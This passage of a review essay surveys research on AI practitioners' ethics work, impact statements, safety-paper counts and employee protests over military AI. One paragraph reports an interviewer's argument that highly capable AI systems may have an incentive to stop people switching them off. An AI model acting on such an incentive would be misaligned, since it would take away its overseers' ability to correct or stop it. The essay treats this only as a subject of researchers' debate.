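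The teams usually looked for security flaws in advance, but they often learned about unfairness from customers' complaints or the press. Few seem to have been confident that their products were fair. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some. Even people who recognised a problem could not always fix it. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, but another group collected the data and supplied very few. The separation between model builders and data collectors was a serious obstacle, because most interviewees said that improving the data was the best way to make a product fairer.

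Holstein and colleagues sought out some interviewees whose products had already been in the news for bias, and they acknowledge that these people may have been unusually motivated. The interviews are therefore good evidence that willing teams met obstacles, but much weaker evidence about teams that did not care.

Around the same time, large technology companies were hiring people to take charge of ethics. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls them "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for getting a project done across the organisation. It draws on interviews with 17 people, nearly all of them ethics owners, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and on other fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners. Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed mainly because of outside pressure, which had grown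 after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

The ethics owners struggled to say what their companies meant by ethics or which department it belonged in. Ethics overlapped with legal review, policy, research, content moderation and product design, all of which already had managers. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it. Executives listen to that argument, but it limits what an ethics owner can ask for, because some harms cost the company nothing. Metcalf and colleagues warn that the industry may absorb ethics into its older commitments to meritocracy, free markets and technical solutions to every problem.

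Many organisations had nobody whose job was responsible AI work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing this work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered outside their official role, and 14 worked on their projects alone. One recalled that people reacted to the subject by asking "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in performance reviews, but in several cases they had found possible bias in models due for release, which led the company to set up a full-time team.

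Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the media. Some employees used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. A few interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. The researchers do not say how many left or why, so the departures are only weak evidence that people left because of the work.

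### Whose responsibility is it?

Even a well-staffed ethics team has trouble when no single group controls the whole product. Many AI systems combine a model from one supplier with data from another and software from a third. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about this arrangement for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), dividing work into modules can lead people to take responsibility only for the components they control and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

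Suppose one company trains a speech recogniser, a second uses it to build software that scores job interviews, and an employer uses the scores to reject applicants. The software gives lower scores to people with strong accents. The first company's engineers can say they never designed the recogniser for hiring. The second company's engineers did not train it, and the employer cannot inspect it. Each has a reasonable excuse, and nobody tests the complete system on the people it affects.

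*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers in industry wanted to prevent harm but ultimately assigned the main responsibility to the people using their systems. They mostly thought of harm as physical, and treated responsibility as a matter of contracts, customers and the law. Only one, who worked on healthcare AI, felt personally responsible for the well-being of some users. Developers may find it harder to pass on responsibility when they can picture an injured patient, but one case is weak evidence for this.

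In spring 2022, Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations who were trying to ship AI products while following responsible AI principles (*It is currently hodgepodge*, 2023). They found that both top-down arrangements, led by senior managers, and bottom-up ones placed burdens on particular roles and made it harder for people in those roles to uphold the principles.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 specialists in the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They concluded that existing ways of managing these risks were disjointed and inconsistent. They also asked the specialists about two methods from safety engineering. One lists the ways each component could fail. The other maps how the parts of a system, including the people involved, control and affect each other, and looks for dangers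 in those interactions. The second method seems well suited to modular products, because it examines interactions that engineers overlook when they consider only their own component. The specialists thought both methods could provide useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. These were first impressions, as the specialists did not try the methods on a real product during the study.

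### An ethics worker without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what stops ethics staff from acting. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, but their evidence about life inside the companies comes from the interviews. The interviewees' names below are pseudonyms from the paper.

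Problems begin when a company creates an ethics team but gives it little power. Product teams do not have to consult it early, and it cannot insist on changes before a launch. The product team may have to pay for replacing a flawed dataset out of its own budget. Kate, who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, said that people were always happy to help. Colleagues are often friendly, but they are not obliged to act.

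Ethics workers therefore have to persuade people. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to find out who had the most influence on a product team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' help but had to avoid contacting them too often. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs". They put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the teams that most needed advice could get the least.

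Teams get harder to persuade as the launch approaches. Product managers decide how a team spends its time, and their bosses expect them to meet the launch date. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any major change would cause a delay. Interviewees said that reviews went much better while a product was still an idea, but most companies did not require a review at that stage.

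Another obstacle is that companies judge product teams by figures such as revenue, number of users and engagement, while the benefits of preventing harm are hard to count. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, said his team had to prove that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw anyone prove this.

A made-up example shows why it is so hard to prove that a safeguard is worth the money. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 million in revenue and has a 10% chance of preventing a scandal that would cost $20 million. It would save $2 million on average, twice what it costs, so the company should adopt it on financial grounds alone. But the $1 million loss will appear in the next quarter's accounts, while the 10% and the $20 million are guesses, so a manager who demands firm evidence will reject the safeguard.

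Engineers reasonably complained that ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness but often could not say clearly what score to reach, such as 80% or 85%. There was usually no legal standard, and the right score depended on what fairness meant for that product.

Frequent reorganisations undo much of the persuasion that ethics workers have done. James had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker who relied on a good relationship with one manager has to start again with the next, whereas a rule still applies when the manager changes.

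Employees who act on ethical concerns bear most of the risk themselves, even when their company has announced a commitment to ethics. If they fail to persuade a product team, they can drop the matter or go over its manager's head, which may damage their careers. Dave had started the ethics work at his company but left because he feared he would have to become a whistle-blower without any protection. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. They said that people from marginalised groups often felt more obliged to speak up and faced more hostility when they did.

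Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some ethics staff were unknown to the people they most needed to influence.

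A few companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for any use the assessment classed as sensitive. Interviewees mostly liked this system, which spares individuals from having to stop a launch alone. They also wanted regulation, partly to make executives pay attention and partly to get clearer standards. Nobody compared these companies' products with those of other companies, so it is unknown whether formal review prevented more harm.

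### Researchers confronted with arguments about catastrophe

Ethics staff mostly worked on present harms such as bias. To find out how ordinary researchers thought about more advanced AI, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The sample therefore depended much less on personal contacts than those in the company studies, though people still had to agree to a long conversation.

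Three quarters of the researchers said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build something like AGI, a term that Gates left vague. Of these, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% mentioned one between 50 and 200 years away, and 28% were very uncertain. Some mentioned several dates. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so these dates reflect opinion in early 2022.

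Gates then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. Researchers were divided on both. Some thought developers would solve the first problem in the normal course of their work, or would find dangerous faults by testing systems before releasing them. Others said people have badly aligned goals too, or that alignment does not need to be perfect. The most common replies to the second argument were that designers would not give a system goals that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AIs would supervise it.

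Most of these objections accept that something could go wrong but assume that someone will prevent it. This assumption also affected who wanted to help. Of the 55 researchers who discussed working on alignment, only 13 were potentially interested. Others said the problem was not theirs to address or they had different skills and priorities. Many researchers believed that companies, governments or society would keep matters under control. Engineers in the company studies made a similar assumption when they treated fairness as the job of an ethics team. Leaving the work to other people is sensible if those people exist and have the power to act.

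Of the 58 researchers Gates asked, 24 (41%) said they had changed their minds during the interview. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had, the share would be 25%. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

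These effects look larger than those of the short texts in Field's 2025 experiment. A long conversation may be more persuasive because people can raise objections and hear replies. But Gates had no comparison group, and people may tell a friendly interviewer out of politeness that a conversation mattered. A "lasting effect" could also mean that someone became more sceptical. The 15% who reported doing something new are more convincing evidence, although nobody checked what they had done.

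Some opinions were not firm. Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it would arrive. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. A survey would have recorded only one answer from each of them, and that answer might have depended on how long they had been thinking about the question.

### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

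Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied people who had already accepted such arguments. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they examine the shared practices and assumptions through which the AI safety community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with ideas from effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority). Online forums, prize competitions and other activities bring in new members and produce the research and forecasts that members rely on.

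The announcement of an earlier talk by Ahmed at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described a culture that combines moral convictions with claims about knowledge. Members of this culture work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on public debate about AI.

This argument affects how much weight the community's agreement should carry, but it does not show that their beliefs are wrong, because people can learn true things from a web forum. If 50 people give similar estimates of the risk of extinction, their agreement is better evidence if they reached those estimates independently than if they had all read the same essays and discussed them with each other. The high estimates at the 2026 summit of safety leaders may therefore represent far fewer than 59 independent judgments.

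The paper's critical approach is also a reason for some caution. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists appears to constrain what computer scientists can publish, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). One editor, Jacob Metcalf, had co-written the study of ethics owners. The AI ethics community also has conferences, shared texts and moral convictions, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine it in similar depth. Their work therefore cannot show whether safety researchers are more insular than their critics.

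*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) studied the same community from the inside. Its author interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to find out which beliefs they shared and which they disputed, because many of their ideas existed only in conversation. The author asked, among other things, what mistakes the community had made, and told people to give their own views rather than defer to others. That approach is good for finding out how much individual experts disagree, but it cannot show how much they normally rely on each other's judgment, which is Ahmed and colleagues' main concern.

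### Fieldwork in 2025 and 2026

Field and colleagues asked researchers about automated AI research. Two other recent studies are about what practitioners count as evidence of harm and what they consider responsible.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents from all backgrounds thought it valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Still, many technical participants criticised their field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score. The main barriers to doing this research were practical, especially a lack of time, money and access to participants.

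The disagreement resembles the one between ethics staff and product teams, although most of these respondents were academics. In both settings, people give more weight to numbers than to accounts of someone's experience. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and ten of the 17 interviewees had some experience of research with people or something close to it. Resistance to such research may therefore be stronger than they found.

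The other study, *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, November 2026), argues that practitioners often work out what an ethical principle means while they are building something. Much of the earlier fieldwork relies on the idea of a gap between the principles that organisations announce and what their staff do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that this idea is too simple because it assumes that people start with a clear principle and then fail to apply it.

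An interview study conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, including developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and staff of charities and companies. All opposed exploitation, so a lack of moral concern could not easily explain their different choices. One worked for an organisation with a chatbot for people who might be victims. The chatbot has no user accounts, does not record IP addresses and has a button for leaving quickly, because an abuser might be watching the screen. Another, who did online investigations, wanted to collect and link as much data as possible and thought privacy should give way when someone was being exploited.

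Both were trying to protect victims, and each acted consistently with their own idea of how to do it. A company-wide principle of "respect for privacy" would not settle their disagreement, because the investigator also accepted a duty to keep the data secure. Training them to follow their principles more faithfully might make their designs differ more. This case is the best evidence for Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument.

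They identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

| Where the concern disappears | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator who looked for patterns in visa, travel and financial records had almost nothing to say about the risk of racial profiling |
| Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said that most companies cared little about exploited workers and had to put revenue first |
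| People cannot act on it, or pass it on | A researcher lacked the money and contacts to work with the people a tool would affect; a developer said that ethics was up to the "applicator" of a technology |
| It does not last in the finished system | Organisations stopped maintaining tools after staff left |

However, some of these examples do look like a gap between principle and practice, because the researcher knew what responsible development required and could not do it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel show that "gap" poorly describes cases in which people understand a principle differently, but the word still seems fair when people lack money or authority. They also note that most earlier research took place in commercial technology companies, where commercial incentives and weak authority could plausibly explain the difference between commitments and conduct. Their findings from anti-trafficking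 work therefore do not refute what Ali and colleagues found in companies.

Some of the new interviews support the earlier emphasis on authority and time. A researcher at an international organisation refused to share information about victims with law enforcement, and was able to because the unit's official task was protection. Another team decided that collecting photographs of workers would put them at too much risk, although frontline staff wanted the photographs to tell apart people with similar names. One member credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute for the team's careful fieldwork and revisions. Unlike many corporate ethics workers, these people had the authority or time to act on their concerns.

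The developer who left ethics to the "applicator" had a point, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool. But developers choose the data and categories before anyone applies the system, so a police officer who receives a risk score cannot easily tell that the software treats an ordinary migrant's job advertisement as a sign of trafficking.

### The people who did not talk

Small interview studies are a good way to discover that something happens. If one in ten ethics workers has had a particular experience, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁵). The chance is lower when interviewers recruit through friends and colleagues, because people who know each other often work in similar places.

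Such studies cannot show how common an experience is. Rakova and colleagues found 11 volunteers among 26 people. Their sample was not random, and even if it had been, the true share of volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 61%.

Those who refused to take part may also have had different experiences from those who agreed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. Holstein and colleagues encountered similar fears about bad publicity and trade secrets. Some who declined may have had worse experiences than those published, but others may have been satisfied employees who saw little reason to spend an hour describing problems they did not have.

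The interviews also largely leave out people who work with ethics staff. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, only four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. If they had interviewed more product managers, they might have heard complaints, some possibly justified, that ethics advice was vague or arrived too late.

The interviewers' employers could also have influenced the results. Four of the five researchers on Holstein's study worked at least partly for Microsoft Research, and Google employees co-wrote the studies by Ali, Varanasi and Rismani. Such connections can help researchers find interviewees and understand their jobs, but may also make interviewees more careful about what they say. The studies withhold company names to protect interviewees, so readers cannot tell whether some companies treated their ethics staff much better than others.

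Reading these studies as a history of changing attitudes is also risky. Many of the people in the 2019 interviews did ethics work as volunteers, while most of those in the study by Ali and colleagues held ethics jobs. This difference does not show that the work had become a profession, because Ali and colleagues deliberately sought out people with such jobs. The main studies of ethics staff in technology companies had all appeared by the end of 2023, so they offer little evidence of how these jobs changed after the release of ChatGPT and the cuts that some companies made to their ethics teams.

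## What researchers write in papers and impact statements

Anyone can read everything a conference accepts, so evidence from papers doesn't depend on who agrees to an interview. But researchers write papers to get past reviewers. Someone who privately worries about surveillance may leave it out of a paper on image recognition because the reviewers want to see experiments. Papers are therefore good evidence of what researchers think their field rewards, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

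### A hundred influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with "values", meaning qualities treated as desirable in machine learning research. They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They also rated how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

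Technical values dominated. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% explained how the project served a need in society, and 68% mentioned no societal need or effect. One paper discussed possible negative consequences, and another mentioned that there might be some.

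The finding about harm is more reliable than the list of values. Pairs of annotators independently labelled 40% of the papers. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.79 for the discussion of harm but only 0.45 for which values a paper contained. Birhane and colleagues also argue that authors define values such as performance in ways that tend to concentrate power. That claim is about the effects of research and doesn't show that the authors wanted them.

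Only two of the study's 100 papers mention harm, too few to show whether such discussion became more common over the decade. The share of papers with at least one author at a company did rise, from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a "broader impact" section on the work's possible effects on society, "both positive and negative". This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for a whole group at once. The conference drew on much the same profession in 2019, 2020 and 2021, so a sudden jump in how many authors wrote about society is far more likely to come from the rule than from a change in attitudes.

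The rule was mild. The organisers gave little guidance, let researchers doing very theoretical work write that the section was not applicable, and said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The section did not count towards the page limit.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classified 185 (10%) as having in effect opted out. Depending on how ambiguous cases are classified, the figure ranges from 7% to 11%. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. The other three quarters of theory papers included a statement even though they could have opted out.

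The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's co-authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to medicine without using any of the positive words.

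Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely. Ashurst and colleagues report that bias came up in 24% of that sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. Some authors left out negative effects, and others wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

Researchers had mixed feelings about writing impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some valued having to think about the question, while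 others felt unqualified to answer it.

Of the 50 respondents, 56% did not think "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result doesn't establish that a majority of researchers objected to the framing. Those who did object may still have supported some discussion of harm. The anonymous survey was spread through mailing lists and social media, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings in either direction.

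### The change to a checklist in 2021

The following year, the organisers read the feedback from authors and replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on responsible research (NeurIPS, 2021). One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer no without having their paper rejected for it. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page. The organisers also gained the power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

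Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) report in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that the share of accepted papers discussing their impact on society fell in one year from about 90% to 32.9%, or 768 papers. They used software to search for phrases such as "societal impact", then read 12 of the 1,566 papers the search hadn't flagged and found no such discussion. That sample is too small to rule out missed discussions. If a fifth of the unflagged papers discussed their impact in other words, a sample of 12 would still have a 7% chance of including none of them. But even then the true share would be 46%, about half the previous year's.

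Most of the researchers who wrote a statement in 2020 therefore probably did so only because the rule required it. The third who continued in 2021 are better evidence of conviction, but the checklist still asked them about harm, and they might have expected reviewers to look more kindly on a "yes". The fall in statements also exaggerates the loss of serious discussion, because many of those that disappeared may have been disclaimers.

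Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the remaining discussions. Of these, 14% mentioned malicious users, and 18% warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and 2% (five papers) had carried one out. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to place responsibility elsewhere. The engineers in the company interviews who left ethics to whoever used their product did much the same. Researchers have a better excuse than most engineers, because years may pass between a paper and a product. But someone who releases a model can still choose its licence or test it for bias first.

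### Statements and checklists since 2022

Later studies of language research found a similar mixture. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology. Most statements consisted of disclaimers, for example that the researchers had followed the ACL's code of ethics or paid their annotators fairly. More than a third identified no ethical problem. The others usually named bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language or the environment.

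The same team surveyed 200 people and found that members of the public raised worries missing from the papers, including isolation, unemployment and machines that people can't switch off. Language researchers may share these worries but leave them out of ethics statements, because an ethics statement is about the paper it appears in. A paper on machine translation, for example, has no reason to discuss human extinction. When the NLP Community Metasurvey asked about AI in general, over a third of language researchers called a catastrophe plausible.

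EMNLP, another leading language conference, published the responsible-research checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They report that 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" seems too strong, since the question was whether the authors had *discussed* any risks, and an author who answered "no" may still think that risks exist.

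Jinnath and Zhao's other results are better evidence of box-ticking. In 6% of checklists, the answers contradicted each other. Authors had to justify many of their "no" answers, but 45% of those justifications were blank or no longer than ten words. Word count is a rough test, because a short justification such as "We used only public data" can be adequate. But about one in six authors who answered "no" to the question about risks gave no explanation, although the organisers had planned to make the checklists public.

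NeurIPS still has a checklist. Under the guidance reprinted in *ReviewGuard* (2026), answering "N/A" to the question on broader impacts means that the work has no societal impact. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" but explains that it does discuss positive impacts, and that it omits negative ones because its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. The explanation contradicts the answer. Omitting the negative impacts may still have been reasonable, because the guidance does not require papers on generic methods to trace remote misuse.

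According to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), ICML has gone back to impact statements but offers a ready-made sentence for authors who have nothing particular to highlight. The number of ICML papers with a statement therefore reveals very little about the people who wrote them. The article, which draws on its writer's work on studies of the NeurIPS statements, calls many of those statements "fairly vacuous", with words like privacy and fairness but little engagement with existing research. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) blames the format, arguing that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

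### What authors do after a reviewer objects

A better test of conviction is whether authors act on an ethical objection once the person who raised it has no power over them. The conference ICLR makes this test possible because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026. They traced 446 that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public, and compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

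| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing names from data, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that authors complied without being convinced, because it compares the same authors before and after the pressure from reviewers ended.

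The 83% of papers without a substantive change should not all count as cases of indifference. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some flags may have been mistaken. In six, the practice in question was in place before the review. Nishi and colleagues also could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Most importantly, they did not measure how often authors change their methods after a technical objection. If that figure is also about 17%, authors act on ethical objections about as often as technical ones. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review in general a "coin flip".

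The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Reviewers may have become more alert to ethical problems, but the conference also grew, accepting more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

Given these results, many of the majority who supported pre-publication review in the 2019 survey may have sincerely wanted such discussions without expecting to redesign an experiment as a result.

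### The share of papers about safety and ethics

An author's choice of research topic is harder to dismiss as a formality than a paragraph written in an hour, because it commits the author to months of work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the most recent count, covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at four conferences on machine learning and AI, three on language and three on ethics.

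A language model sorted the papers into four groups based on their titles and abstracts. The safety group covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, or preventing their misuse. The ethics group covered harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The third group covered the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, and the fourth covered everything else. A second reading removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note.

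By this count, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%), but safety overtook ethics in 2025. Together, the two fields' share rose from about 5% to 12%. But at the seven conferences not devoted to ethics, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

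The classification was fairly reliable. A second language model agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep. It agreed less often on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, but a person who reviewed 34 of those disagreements upheld the original label in 29. In any case, a steady error rate could not produce a thirteenfold rise. A change in vocabulary could explain some of the rise, if researchers who would have called their work "robustness" in 2020 now call it "safety".

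The definition affects the level much more than it affects the trend. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted "safety and reliability" papers from selected companies and universities within research on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other content. Its categories included testing and evaluation.

| Count | Papers included | Period | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
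| Silva | All accepted papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 0.5% |
| Silva | All accepted papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI, universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI, companies | January 2020 to March 2025 | 20% |

The higher figures leave out every company paper on other kinds of AI, and they include work on reliability that Silva placed in a separate group. They therefore do not mean that a fifth of all company research is about safety.

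Even within Silva's data, the share of papers about safety depends heavily on which topics count. Safety papers made up 3.1% of the total over the six years. More than a third of them were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and without these the share would be 2.1%. Only 28 papers, or 0.04% of the total, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or ways of controlling them. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its published research. That goes too far, because many people study interpretability in the hope of detecting a dangerous model, and a count of conference papers leaves out reports that companies publish themselves.

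The growth is also weaker evidence of rising concern than it looks. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) made up 38% of the safety papers. Both became much easier to study once capable language models were widely available, and both are commercially useful because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult them. A researcher could write such a paper out of worry about AI's danger to humanity, or because the topic was new and an employer would pay for the work.

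Safety and ethics papers also differ in whom they mention. Silva found that 78% of ethics abstracts referred to harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, and Silva argues from these findings that the field's idea of humanity excludes them. Part of the contrast arises because Silva classified most work on social bias as ethics and did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. But these definitions don't fully explain why none of the 91 safety papers on testing models for harm and trustworthiness made race a substantial topic, since that category explicitly included biased and unfair outputs.

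## Open letters, protests and resignations

Open letters, protests and resignations can reveal opinions that practitioners keep out of their papers, because they don't need reviewers' approval. But they are a biased sample of those opinions. The organisers of a letter choose its wording and whom to approach, and people asked to sign must accept or refuse the whole text. Journalists report letters signed by famous people and resignations announced in alarming posts, and rarely notice people who leave quietly.

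A professor who signs a letter about weapons that other people might build risks almost nothing, while an employee who signs a complaint about her own company's contract could lose a promotion or her job.

### The letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published two letters in 2015. Signers of the January letter recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but did not call for any work to stop. Thousands of people signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and prominent academics such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel six years earlier, also signed.

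Researchers had nothing to lose by calling for more research, and some could get grants from it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to fund. The signatures are weak evidence that researchers feared AI, because the research agenda published with the letter covered jobs, law and self-driving cars as well as the control of very capable systems. Yann LeCun signed the letter and later became one of the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

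In the July letter, signers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, along with more than 17,000 other people. Most of them would have given up nothing under a ban unless they or their employers took military money. Over the next ten years, governments discussed such weapons at the United Nations but did not agree on a treaty banning them.

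### Google employees and military work

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel Project Maven and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. Signing was riskier than in 2015, because employees were complaining by name about a contract their own managers had approved.

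In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue other work with the military. Google made this large concession even though only a small share of staff had signed, about 4.7% of the 85,050 people its parent company, Alphabet, employed that March. Most of the conference authors surveyed in 2019 supported Google's decision. They were a different group from Google's staff, but their support suggests that far more people may agree with a protest than join it.

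Google reversed this concession in February 2025, when it dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

Employees objected again, with less success. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Three months later, some of them told Time magazine that they had received no meaningful response. In spring 2025 about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join a trade union, partly because Google had abandoned its promise on weapons.

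In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days, and its leaders said the contract contained similar limits.

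### Protests about discrimination

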